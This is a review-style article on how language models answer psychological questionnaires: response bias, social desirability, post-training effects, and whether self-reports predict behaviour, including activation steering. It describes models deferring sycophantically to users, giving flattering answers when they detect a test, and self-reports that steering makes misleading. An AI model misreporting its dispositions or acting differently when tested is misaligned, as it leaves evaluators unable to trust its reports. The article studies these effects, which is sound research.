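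Comparing the models with the median person somewhat understates their bias relative to people, since noise in one person's answers inflates the estimate of that person's bias. When Meyer and colleagues removed this noise by averaging the human answers first, the proprietary models were more biased than people on every trait. Ten models are too few for a separate analysis, and stronger ones have come out since the tests in April and May 2026. The figure of 81 to 90% therefore mainly describes small and medium-sized open-weight models, and it would probably be lower for the best current models.

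### How the choice of items can create a profile

Researchers score a questionnaire by flipping the answers to the reverse-keyed items (on a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 becomes a 2) and averaging all the answers. Model A scores 4 on forward-keyed items alone and looks neurotic, but scores 2 on reverse-keyed items alone and looks calm. On an even mixture it scores 3, its true level. The expected score is θ + b(1 − 2p), where p is the proportion of reverse-keyed items. A researcher could give model A any score from 2 to 4 by choosing the mixture, whereas model B would score 4 with any mixture.

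Real models behave much like model A. Meyer and colleagues tested models with Big Five questionnaires and with questionnaires and gambling tasks on risk, then scored each model separately on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The two profiles were nearly the same for the average person but often very different for the models. The average size of the bias was 0.09 for the average person, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open-weight ones. The bias was larger for risk than for personality, perhaps because training data contain more about personality tests.

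Researchers normally check a questionnaire with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to its items rise and fall together across respondents and has a maximum of 1. This check would miss the problem, because if every item is forward-keyed, a shared bias makes the answers rise and fall together just as a shared trait would. On questionnaires with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alpha was between .85 and .96, which most researchers would take as a sign of a well-defined trait. On questionnaires that balanced forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, it fell to around zero or below.

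Across 29 scales and tasks, models' answers were less consistent when a higher proportion of items were reverse-keyed (r = −.95, compared with −.41 for people). Response bias can therefore make a questionnaire highly reliable even if it fails to predict behaviour. Contreras's questionnaire was also reliable but failed to predict behaviour, though bias may not have been the cause.

Behavioural tasks have the same weakness. If the risky gamble is always option B, a model that prefers the letter B appears to like risk. Consistency on these tasks also fell sharply once the risky option appeared equally often under each label. Each model's bias was fairly stable within one type of instrument but less consistent between questionnaires and tasks. A questionnaire and a task could therefore correlate weakly because each mostly measures a different bias. If so, the weak correlation would be poor evidence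 about whether models act on their attitudes.

Response bias is less of a problem in an experiment with one model and two conditions, because a constant bias cancels out in the comparison unless ratings reach the end of the scale. It doesn't cancel out if the treatment changes the bias. A treatment that adds several paragraphs to the prompt might change which numbers the model tends to give, and a researcher who used only forward-keyed items could not distinguish this from a change in attitude.

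### Option order, labels and wording

The best-known human response bias is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. It describes the models poorly as a group, because some lean towards high numbers and others towards low ones. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) likewise reports that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". It also cites a test by Daniel Braun with 37,975 question variations, in which models leaned towards "no" in English, the opposite of the human tendency.

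Models can also prefer particular answer labels. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2024 study in which the correct answers were spread evenly over four options. LLaMA-30B chose A 35% of the time and D only 16%, while GPT-3.5 favoured C. The preference was mainly for the letter, not its position in the list, and it shrank considerably when the researchers removed the letters. Neither telling the models that the order was random nor asking them to reason first removed the preference.

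Those models are old, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested frontier models on moral verdicts and separated the effects of the answer word, its printed position, its label and the verdict it stands for. The bias differed from model to model, and its largest hidden component was where a balanced design had shown the least bias. Swapping "yes" and "no" while keeping everything else fixed may therefore make a biased model look unbiased, since two biases can cancel in the average.

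Rating scales have order effects too. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer options moved the average response of Phi-3-mini, a small model, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. To address this, the study reversed the order for half of the sampled answers to each question. Meyer and colleagues reversed the options for entire questionnaires, and the link between reverse-keyed items and consistency remained. This makes sense because a bias that pushes all the answers the same way still does so when every scale is reversed. Reversing the scale for half the items within a questionnaire might separate trait from bias without new items, but Meyer and colleagues have not tested this.

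Asking the same question many times does little to reduce bias, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that is present in every run. In one analysis that Didenko and colleagues cite, going from 1 to 20 repetitions raised an index of how well the results generalise only from .347 to .365. Varying the order of the options or the wording of the question would be a better use of the same number of runs.

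Models can keep roughly the same ranking even when their scores change. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models choices between two defensible actions that reflect different cultural values. Changing the assigned role, the topic, the language or the amount of randomness moved scores by more than 20% of the scale but largely preserved the order of the models. This is useful for ranking models, but a stable ranking does not prove that the underlying values are stable, because response biases are stable too.

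### Social desirability

Reverse-keyed items do not detect a bias towards socially desirable answers. A model with this bias will agree that it keeps its cool and deny that it worries, as a calm respondent would, so the equations above treat social desirability as part of the trait. Meyer and colleagues therefore argue that social desirability cannot be the bias they measured. For the same reason, even a perfectly balanced questionnaire can make a model look better than it is.

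Early studies noticed that models gave flattering answers about themselves before anyone had a good way to measure this. *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (2023) found prosocial profiles in several models, and scores often changed between two rounds of testing. In 2024, Aadesh Salecha and colleagues reported that models gave more desirable answers when they could tell they were taking a personality test.

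Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured the effect with a method from research on job applicants. Nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families played 50 personas with known Big Five traits. Each persona answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. On ordinary ratings of 60 statements, scores moved in the desirable direction under the second instruction for all nine models on all five traits, and all 45 shifts were significant.

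Okada and colleagues then arranged the same statements in 30 pairs. The two statements in a pair concerned different traits but were about equally desirable, and the persona indicated which one described it better. Only 4 of the 45 shifts were now significant, since choosing one statement over the other did little to make the persona look good. But the scores reflected the personas' assigned traits less accurately, although most correlations stayed at .50 or above. This loss of accuracy may be partly due to having 30 answers instead of 60.

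Instructing a model to make a good impression shows how much its ratings can shift, but not how much they shift without that instruction. The matched pairs are still a sensible precaution for researchers who use personas as stand-ins for people. Researchers studying the model itself face a harder problem, because they may have no honest condition to compare with. Post-training may have fixed a desirable self-description that the model gives under any instruction.

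### What post-training may add

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires designed for humans, on subjects from anxiety to religion. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in scores between models. The researchers named it the Pinocchio dimension because models at one end were more likely to describe themselves as having an inner life.

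People's ratings of the items only partly supported this name. Items at that end described more inner experience, but they were also less socially desirable, and desirability had the larger coefficient (−.41, against .23 for inner experience). The six rated properties explained 22% of the variation in how strongly items related to the dimension.

Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* that this one dimension is a mixture of two, which they call A and B. Scale A covers distress, loss of control, personal flaws and ambitions such as gaining power. One of its items is "Small setbacks can feel like disasters to me." Scale B covers warmth, absorption, inner dialogue and a sense of meaning, with items such as "Even little things can make me happy."

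According to the theory, post-training adds the warm self-description (B) and suppresses first-person claims of distress and other unsafe states (A). The resulting questionnaire, the Pinocchio Inventory, has 24 items per scale, with scores from 0 to 1.

Plisiecki and colleagues tested the theory by comparing 67 base models with their post-trained versions, all from a larger sample of 206 open-weight models. Post-training raised B in 62 of the 67 pairs, by .20 on average, and the average change was positive for each of the 11 organisations in the sample.

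The evidence for suppression is weaker. Post-training raised A by .04 on average, so it does not generally reduce claims of distress. The reduction appears mainly in larger models. Size was almost unrelated to A among base models (r = .11), but larger post-trained models had lower scores (r = −.42). Plisiecki and colleagues had not predicted this pattern, but it also appeared in 11 of 14 comparisons within a single generation of a model family. The clearest case is Qwen3.5-35B, whose score on A fell from .47 to .08 after post-training.

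The other evidence for suppression comes from asking models to answer as a typical person instead of as themselves. Among 41 models, the quarter with the lowest A scores endorsed distress items at .19 as themselves and at .47 as a simulated person. The quarter with the highest scores hardly changed, going from .54 to .58. In Qwen3.5-35B, the gap between the two ways of answering grew from −.02 to +.37 with post-training. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that the low-scoring models can readily produce these answers but withhold them when answering as themselves.

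Yet the gap alone does not show that anything is being withheld. "My heart pounds or races" is true of most people at times and false of a language model, so a model that answered both versions accurately would show a large gap. Items such as "I put in only as much effort as is strictly necessary" would test this better, because a researcher could check the answer against the model's work. Base models also showed a small gap (.09 on average), so the gap did not begin with post-training.

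Researchers disagree about how to interpret models' trained denials of preferences and experience. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), which tested 115 models, treats these denials as misrepresentation learned in training. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, examined the internal activations of open-weight models and found no clear evidence that denials of sentience were untruthful. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues, more cautiously, that an answer directly shaped by training is not evidence about experience at all.

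The cautious view seems right, and it applies equally to the warm answers and the denials. Caution also matters in experiments unrelated to consciousness, because a trained denial can make a manipulation check fail even though the treatment worked.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

Meyer and colleagues found mostly bias, while Plisiecki and colleagues found two dimensions whose scores correlated at .93 with those from eight months earlier. A stable bias would also produce that correlation. Only 4 of the 24 items in each Pinocchio Inventory scale are reverse-keyed, so by the formula θ + b(1 − 2p), two thirds of a model's bias goes into its score. Plisiecki and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that raw scores correlate at about .6 with an index of acquiescence, which they built from pairs of statements with opposite meanings.

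However, bias cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not explain why the two scales differ. They have the same proportion of reverse-keyed items, so if models differed only in bias, each model would score nearly the same on A and B. When Plisiecki and colleagues wrote three versions of the questionnaire with no shared wording, scores for the same scale correlated at .84 across versions, but scores for different scales correlated at only .27. In the larger sample, adjusting for acquiescence reduced the correlation between A and B from .36 to .03, so bias does seem to explain why the scales overlap.

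The claim that post-training produces the warm self-description is less well supported than the claim that there are two dimensions. Base models cannot follow a chat format, so Plisiecki and colleagues restricted their answers to the numbers on the scale, while the post-trained models mostly answered through a chat template. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of training and answer format.

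Post-training may also have increased yea-saying on scale A. It raised scores on every group of forward-keyed items, by .09 to .20, but lowered the score on the reverse-keyed items, such as those about staying calm, by .22. Since scoring flips the reverse-keyed answers, the post-trained models agreed more with both statements about distress and statements about calm.

Meyer and colleagues' formula gives a rise in bias of at least .15 from these figures. If the items in scale B attracted the same extra agreement, about half of the .20 rise in B would be yea-saying. This is a rough estimate from four reverse-keyed items, and post-training might well teach an assistant to describe itself as calm for other reasons. Still, the estimate suggests that the true increase in warmth is smaller than the headline figure.

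Meyer and colleagues' statistical model could also miss real differences between language models, because it includes only a human trait and a general bias. If a language model had a stable pattern of answers that cut across the human traits, much of that pattern would be counted as error. Kriegmair and Wulff's *Machine individuality* (2026) shows that such patterns exist. Ten open-weight models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 properties, such as how exciting or concrete each word is, producing 74.9 million ratings. Kriegmair and Wulff split the variation in these ratings into agreement among models, each model's general bias, each model's own reaction to particular words, and noise.

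Those individual reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34% for its association with gender. They were also consistent within each model, as a model's unusual ratings on one property were easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the others than from those of other models. Wulff is an author of both studies, and their results are compatible. Models differ in stable ways, but human personality questionnaires measure those differences poorly.

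The two accounts are therefore compatible on most points, though they differ on how much to trust a questionnaire with few reverse-keyed items. A version of the Pinocchio Inventory with 12 reverse-keyed items in each scale would show how much of A and B remains, but not whether either scale predicts what a model does. Plisiecki and colleagues limit their claims to how models present themselves.

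## Under what conditions do self-reports predict behaviour?

Most studies that found a weak link between self-report and behaviour asked models broad questions and measured behaviour in a separate session. Either choice could hide a real link. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (June 2026), Rafal Kocielnik, Pengrui Han and colleagues asked specific questions and measured behaviour in the same session. They found an average correlation of .40 between what models said and what they did on three tasks, which is close to the usual figure for people. This result partly supports self-report, although Kocielnik and Han had earlier helped to make the case against it in *The Personality Illusion*.

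### The Theory of Planned Behavior

The questions came from the Theory of Planned Behavior, which Icek Ajzen developed to predict specific human actions. According to the theory, the immediate cause of an action is the intention to perform it. That intention depends on the person's attitude towards the action, the social pressure they feel to do it (the subjective norm) and how far they believe they can do it (perceived behavioural control). People carry out their intentions only if they actually have control over the action, so the theory gives no reason to expect intentions to predict automatic reactions.

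A questionnaire based on the theory of planned behaviour has to match the behaviour it predicts in target, action, context and time. Ajzen's *Constructing a Theory of Planned Behavior Questionnaire* gives the example of patients recovering from surgery, where the behaviour is exercising for at least 20 minutes, three times a week, for the next three months. The questions about attitude, social pressure, control and intention all repeat that definition, and three months later the researcher asks the patients whether they did it. Questions like these can predict behaviour well. In a study described by Ajzen and colleagues, women's attitudes to breastfeeding, measured late in pregnancy, correlated .67 with how they were feeding their babies six weeks after the birth.

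Kocielnik and colleagues wrote similar questions for models. Before a card game, a model rated a statement that began "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently". The statement specified the action (playing cautiously), the target (the cards), the context (the game) and the time (the next 20 rounds). The Big Five questionnaire includes items such as "I see myself as someone who worries a lot", which counts towards a neuroticism score. Neurotic people tend to take fewer risks, but this item doesn't mention risk, cards or the game.

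### The experiment

Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B. For each of four tasks, they wrote questions about two strategies.

| Task | What the model does | Strategies in the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over, for 20 rounds | Loss-averse, or gain-seeking |
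| Sycophancy | Answers 52 moral dilemmas, then answers again after a user suggests the opposite | Independent judgement, or deferring to the user when uncertain |
| Honesty | Answers 30 knowledge questions and rates its confidence twice | Calibrated confidence, or keeping confidence stable |
| Implicit bias | Assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to social groups | Unbiased categorisation, or fast and intuitive categorisation |

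Each questionnaire covered one strategy, and the behaviour score measured how closely the model's behaviour fitted that strategy, so a model that never gives way to the user scores high when the questions are about independent judgement and low when they are about deferring. A positive correlation means that the model's behaviour fitted a strategy more closely when the model had endorsed it more strongly. The instructions never told the model to act consistently with its answers.

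Kocielnik and colleagues gave models the questionnaire and the task either in the same session or in separate ones. To get variation within each model, they combined three system prompts, three levels of randomness and three random seeds, which makes 27 settings. Running each setting both ways gives 54 observations for each model and task. In another version, they replaced the settings with 30 personas, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians.

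### Same session and separate sessions

The table gives average correlations within models. For the Big Five, it lists the two traits that human research links to each task, and a positive number means the correlation runs in the same direction as in humans.

| Task | Planned Behavior scale | Same session | Separate sessions | Big Five traits, same session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | .67 | .53 | .05 and .07 |
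| Sycophancy | Intention | .47 | −.07 | .06 and −.03 |
| Risk-taking | Intention | .22 | .12 | .02 and .06 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −.59 | −.66 | −.09 and −.03 |

The average of .40 covers honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking, with two scales for each. Including implicit bias lowers it to .25. For comparison, a 2001 meta-analysis by Armitage and Conner found a correlation of about .47 between people's intentions and their behaviour.

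The same-session correlation varied widely between models. Averaged across all four tasks, it was .75 for Claude Haiku 4.5, .72 for Qwen3 235B, slightly negative for Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 72B, and −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The implicit bias task only partly explains Sonnet's negative average. Sonnet's correlations were also −.73 on honesty and −.40 on sycophancy, so its behaviour tended to match the strategy it had endorsed less strongly.

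In separate sessions, the correlation for sycophancy disappeared. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 (.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (.66) still had a clearly positive average correlation across tasks, while Qwen3 235B's fell from .72 to −.14. The correlation for honesty remained stronger on average, but mainly because three models had correlations between .86 and .97. Seven of the others were at .15 or below.

Kocielnik and colleagues explain the pattern by how much each behaviour depends on the conversation. They correlated each model's behaviour in the two kinds of session and found .98 for implicit bias, .45 for honesty, .41 for risk-taking and −.02 for sycophancy. Ratings about sycophancy were fairly stable (.59), so the change was mostly in the behaviour. They argue that training has fixed the models' word associations, so these stay the same whatever the conversation contains. This is plausible, although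 the experiment did not vary training. Stable behaviour is also not enough for self-reports to predict it. Risk-taking in the card game was almost as stable as honesty, but its correlation with self-reports from separate sessions was only .12.

Personas made the models' answers more repeatable but did not restore the link between those answers and behaviour. The correlation between intention ratings in the two kinds of session rose from .53 to .67, but in separate sessions the correlation between ratings and behaviour reached only .09 for sycophancy and fell from .53 to .38 for honesty. Most of the persona descriptions did not mention risk or deference, so there was little reason for a discus thrower and a bus driver, for example, to act differently. Still, researchers who use personas as stand-ins for people should not take consistent answers as a sign that the personas will act in character.

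### A common cause or priming?

If a model's self-ratings correlate with its behaviour in the same session, something stable in the model could be shaping both. The questionnaire and the model's answers could also be priming the behaviour, since they are still in its context window.

Suppose an agent gives the highest rating to a statement that it intends to use independent judgement, and then keeps all its answers when a user disagrees. A stable tendency may have caused both, in which case the agent would have kept its answers without the questionnaire, or the questionnaire may have primed the agent to keep answers it would otherwise have changed. The transcript would be the same either way, so repeating the session cannot show which explanation is right. The researcher has to run the task without the questionnaire and check whether the agent still keeps its answers.

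When Kocielnik and colleagues did this, the models' behaviour changed substantially:

| Questionnaire in the session | Answers changed to agree with the user | Cards turned over |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 8.9 |
| Independent judgement, or loss-averse strategy | 0% | 8.1 |
| Deferring when uncertain, or gain-seeking strategy | 43% | 18.9 |
| Big Five | 17% | 13.2 |

These figures are better evidence of priming than the fall in the correlation is. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 almost never gave way after answering the questionnaire, but did so most of the time without it. A safety evaluator who asked about independent judgement and then measured sycophancy in the same session would have concluded that these models were almost never sycophantic.

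The Big Five questionnaire mentions neither strategy but still changed behaviour on both tasks, so the models were not simply carrying out intentions they had just stated. The wording of the questions may matter more than the ratings. A researcher could test this by leaving the questions in the session and replacing the model's ratings with different ones, which Kocielnik and colleagues did not do.

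Questions can also change people's behaviour. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found a small average effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation. In one study, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. The models' fall from 55% to zero is much larger, perhaps because the whole questionnaire is still in the model's context when it acts.

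Separate sessions rule out this kind of priming, but a correlation across sessions may not reflect a lasting disposition. The two sessions shared a system prompt, which could have influenced both the rating and the behaviour. The group has since described its result more narrowly in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026), writing that specific intentions agree with behaviour only within a session, and only for behaviour under the model's control. In the new study, they took the two measures in separate sessions because a shared session "invites priming".

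### Fifty-four runs of one model

The confidence interval around the .40 is narrow (.37 to .43) because the analysis treats every run as a separate observation. For every task except the card game, though, the correlation comes almost entirely from the difference between the two strategies, with no clear trend within either one.

Suppose a model always rates independent judgement 7 and deferring 3, and never changes an answer. Its behaviour score is 1 in the 27 runs with questions about independence and 0 in the 27 runs with questions about deferring. The correlation is 1, but the 54 runs establish only one fact, that the model rates independence higher and acts independently. If it had always changed its answer, the same ratings would have produced a correlation of −1. So if models' ratings were unrelated to their behaviour, we would see strong correlations, some positive and some negative,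 rather than correlations near zero.

Kocielnik and colleagues report significant correlations in the direction they expected for 41 of 77 combinations of model, task and scale, against 2.5% expected by chance if the runs were independent. Eight of the 41 are negative correlations on the implicit bias task. On the other three tasks, 33 of the 64 available correlations were significantly positive and 9 were significantly negative. Nine is far more than chance would produce with independent runs, so the tests find significance too often.

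Counting each model once is safer. The correlation was positive for 10 of 11 models on honesty, 8 of 10 on sycophancy and 8 of 11 on risk-taking, and only the honesty result would be unlikely to arise by chance. In an additional analysis that allowed for similarity between runs of the same model, Kocielnik and colleagues still found a positive association for sycophancy, but with an interval from .09 to .98. Same-session self-reports probably predict behaviour in these models, but how strongly is very uncertain.

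The honesty result has a further weakness, because its two strategies are not opposites. A model can both be well calibrated and keep its confidence stable, and no single measure of behaviour covers both. Part of the .67 may therefore reflect a difference between two ways of scoring.

The card game gives the best evidence that ratings can track behaviour, even though its headline correlation was the weakest of the three. Its runs showed a trend within each strategy. Kocielnik and colleagues also paired runs that had the same settings but different strategies, and correlated the difference in stated intention with the difference in the number of cards turned over. The correlation was .46, compared with −.02 for the same test on sycophancy.

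The comparison with the Big Five also needs care, because under the 27 settings a model's Big Five scores in one session barely correlated with its scores in the other (.01 to .10). The differences between runs were therefore mostly noise and could not have predicted behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues reject this explanation because the items for each trait agreed with one another, but agreement within one run does not show that the score will be similar in the next. The Big Five questionnaire also had no pair of strategies to create two clusters.

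The personas make the comparison somewhat fairer, at least for openness, because they made it much more repeatable (.61). With personas, openness correlated .21 with behaviour in the same-session card game, and stated intention only .13. On sycophancy, intention was still a much better predictor (.41, against about zero for agreeableness). Specific questions seem to help on some tasks, but Taubenfeld and colleagues got weak results even with closely matched dilemmas, which suggests that specificity is not enough.

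The .40 is close to the human figure of .47 mostly by coincidence. Human studies compare different people and often measure behaviour weeks or months after the questionnaire. Kocielnik and colleagues compared runs of one model, with the questions still in its context. The .40 is evidence about these models under these conditions and does not support using them in place of people.

### Is the negative result for implicit bias a success?

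Kocielnik and colleagues included implicit bias as a check on the theory. Intentions should not govern automatic associations, so they should not predict this task the way they predict the others. The correlation was −.59, which the researchers count as support for the theory. They cite evidence that people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it, and conclude that models with stronger intentions to be unbiased gave more stereotyped responses.

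This reading is generous, because if both no correlation and a strong negative one would support the theory, the task is a weak test of it. A correlation of −.59 is also not typical of people. Hofmann, Gawronski and colleagues (2005), in *A meta-analysis on the correlation between the implicit association test*, found an average correlation of +.24 between implicit and explicit measures across 126 studies.

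A simpler explanation is that most models probably rated unbiased categorisation above fast, intuitive categorisation, and then matched words to groups in a stereotyped way whichever questionnaire they had seen. The scoring automatically turns that combination into a negative correlation, which was −.97 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −.95 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The correlation shows that a model's behaviour did not fit its stated intention, but not that a stronger intention goes with more bias.

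That claim would require comparing models with each other. The coefficient between models was −.03, but even this is weak evidence, because a biased model loses points under one strategy and gains them under the other. The models also had little opportunity to act on a good intention, since they had to assign every word to one of two groups.

The mismatch between self-reports and behaviour therefore persisted in separate sessions. Someone who used these self-reports to choose an unbiased model would have been misled in both kinds of session.

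### Choosing a questionnaire

An experimenter should ask about the specific behaviour that the task measures. Asking about the opposite strategy also helps, because subtracting one rating from the other removes any general tendency to give high ratings.

To predict what an agent will do when nobody has asked about its intentions, the questionnaire and the task belong in separate sessions, as Kocielnik and colleagues recommend. If they have to share a session, the experiment needs a group of runs without the questionnaire to show how much the questions change the behaviour. A manipulation check can also change the behaviour if it comes before the outcome is measured.

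The runs also need to differ in a way that could plausibly change the behaviour, such as the treatment, the dilemmas or a persona that describes the relevant trait. If they differ only in random seeds and generic system prompts, a correlation near zero may just mean that there was no systematic variation in behaviour to predict.

Even a well-matched questionnaire needs a pilot on the model and task being studied, because the average correlation between self-reports and behaviour was .75 for one Claude model and −.53 for another when both answered identical questions. If the research uses agents in place of people, the pilot should also include human participants, because a model's intentions could predict its actions as well as people's do even if both its intentions and its actions were quite unlike theirs.

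## Do reports and actions have the same source inside the model?

The studies described so far observe models from the outside, by comparing their answers with their choices. When the two disagree, the cause inside the model could be any of several things. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik and colleagues set out three accounts that fit the existing evidence equally well:

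- **Separate representations:** The model describes itself from one internal representation and acts from another, so a change in one leaves the other alone.
- **One representation, two readouts:** The rating and the action draw on the same representation, but the model turns it into a number in one way and into a choice in another.
- **Different states:** The questionnaire and the task put the model in such different states that the mismatch says little about how it represents the trait.

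Better-matched questions might close a gap between ratings and actions if the two reflect different states, but rewording the questions would do little if they have separate sources.

### How activation steering works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which hold the results of the processing so far. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model runs and leaves both the prompt and the weights as they were. Kocielnik and colleagues mostly did it as follows:

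1. Give the model two sets of texts that differ in the trait, such as descriptions of a person who loves to gamble and of a person who never does.
2. Record the activations for both sets, average each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, which points from caution towards risk.
3. Scale the direction to length one (v), then multiply it by the standard deviation of the model's activations along it (σ) and by a dose (α).
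4. Add the result to the activations (h) in the middle layers, at every token, so that the new activations are h + ασv.
5. Run the model again with the direction subtracted. The effect is the difference between the two runs.

The model might connect the text of a persona prompt more readily with a personality questionnaire than with a card game. Steering avoids this problem because it applies the same direction at the same standardised dose whether the model is rating a statement or choosing cards.

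### Steering risk-taking

Kocielnik and colleagues steered four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B). They measured behaviour with the card game and with a task in which the model decides how many times to pump up a balloon that may burst. For self-report, they used a Big Five questionnaire, scored for the profile typical of human risk-takers, and DOSPERT, which asks how likely the respondent is to do each of 30 risky things.

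They built directions by nine methods and compared each with random directions. They counted an effect only if it went the intended way and lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average for the random directions. Each cell in the table is one combination of method, model and outcome measure. The task instructions have twice as many cells for self-report because each method had one version for the card game and one for the balloon task, and they tried both versions on both questionnaires.

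| Source of the direction | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a person's traits (five methods) | 0 of 40 cells | 31 of 40 cells |
| The model's own choices in the task (two methods) | 16 of 16 cells | Typical effect no larger than chance |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task (two methods) | 11 of 16 cells | 24 of 32 cells |

Directions built from trait descriptions made the models describe themselves as risk-takers but had no detectable effect on how they played, even at eight times the standard strength. When Kocielnik and colleagues gave the models the same texts as prompts, the methods ranked similarly. These results agree with the persona experiment in *The Personality Illusion* and raise the same problem for manipulation checks.

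The results also count against one version of the different-states account, in which the games might have been harder to shift than the questionnaires because steering equalises the push but not the starting point. Steering along directions built from the model's own choices shifted behaviour in the games by a median of 42 standard deviations, so the games were not insensitive to steering in general.

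The own-choice directions are less clearly related to a taste for risk. Kocielnik and colleagues ranked versions of the card game by how many cards the model would turn over, then contrasted the activations for high-ranked and low-ranked versions. These versions differ in the number of losing cards and the sums at stake, so the directions may partly encode that the odds are good. A player who thinks the odds are good turns over more cards without becoming fonder of risk, and has no reason to answer a personality questionnaire differently. The directions also kept only 7% of their effect when transferred from one game to the other, so they seem to control play in one game rather than a general disposition.

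Task instructions appeared to be the exception, since they changed both self-report and behaviour. But one of them, "Flip as many cards as possible", is a cue about quantity as well as risk. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for surface features such as quantities, task wording and response format, and removed them from the steering directions. The task instructions then kept about two thirds of their effect on self-report but 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% confidence interval 18 to 47%), which was too little to distinguish from random steering.

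The 32% figure may make the instructions look more superficial than they are. A player takes risks in this game by turning over many cards, so removing the idea of a large quantity probably removes part of the risk-taking too. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the cues may express part of the intended strategy.

### Setting reports against actions

The directions that changed behaviour were nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to those that changed self-report, so moving along one produces almost no movement along the other. By itself, this is weak evidence that reports and actions have different sources, because almost any two unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions.

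A better test is to subtract from each direction the part it shares with the directions that change the other output (behaviour or self-report). After this subtraction, the task-instruction directions kept 97% of their effect on behaviour and 102% on self-report, and the own-choice directions kept 92% on behaviour. These results favour separate representations for behaviour and self-report over a single representation that drives both.

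These results do not settle whether reports and actions have the same source, because directions that are separate where researchers inject them can still converge in later layers. The two sets of directions that moved behaviour barely overlapped at injection, but when Kocielnik and colleagues erased one set from the activations throughout the network, the other lost roughly half its effect. The nine methods could also have missed a direction that moves both reports and actions.

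Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a direction that moves behaviour with one that moves self-report. When both pointed towards risk, or both towards caution, reports and choices moved together as intended in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the self-report direction, reports and choices moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases overall, and in 69 to 89% depending on the model. A model steered this way can describe itself as more cautious while it turns over more cards. These rates reflect only the direction of each change, not its size.

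Anyone with access to a model's weights could therefore make its self-reports misleading. The experiment gives no reason to think that models often get into such states without steering.

It also covers only four small models, one trait and single decisions. Reports and actions might be more closely connected in larger models, but outside researchers cannot test this by steering the leading proprietary models because they have no access to the activations.

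Risk-taking may also be an unusual trait. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large human study in which risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but behaviour in risk tasks was only weakly related to the questionnaires or to behaviour in other tasks. If agents are meant to stand in for people, a model with a similar gap might be more realistic than one whose reports and choices always agreed.

### Self-description after fine-tuning

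Training can change a model's reports and behaviour together, which steering did not do. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a small set of multiple-choice questions about money and lotteries. The model always took the riskier option in these examples, but none of them described the choices as risky. When the researchers asked the model in a new session for one word to describe its behaviour towards risk, it answered "bold", "aggressive" or "reckless" 97% of the time. A version trained on the safer options always answered "cautious".

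The context window held no record of the models' choices, so they could not have copied their answers from a transcript. But the training also changed how they described other people. The risk-seeking model rated "my friend Lucy" as fairly risk-seeking too, though less so than itself. Adding examples in which other people chose normally removed almost all of this spillover and left the model's self-description mostly unchanged.

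Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report something more precise than a general tendency. The researchers invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make, and gave each one random weights for five attributes of the options. A character called Macbeth, for example, might care a lot about a flat's ceiling height and dislike natural light. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini learned these preferences from example choices that never stated the weights.

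Plunkett and colleagues used thousands of new choices to estimate how heavily the models weighed each attribute, then asked the models in separate sessions to report those weights. The reported and estimated weights correlated at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o mini. For versions without the training, the correlations were near zero (.10 and −.01), so common sense does not explain the result. Further training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to about .75.

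This is some of the best evidence that a model's self-report can carry information about its decisions, but it does not show that the model inspects its decision process when it answers. Plunkett and colleagues point out that in the earlier risk experiment, training the model to make risky choices might also have taught it to describe itself as risk-seeking.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) makes a general ability to look inward seem even less necessary. It found that a very small change to the weights was enough to produce this kind of self-description, that a single steering direction could reproduce the effect, and that the representations involved were specific to each domain.

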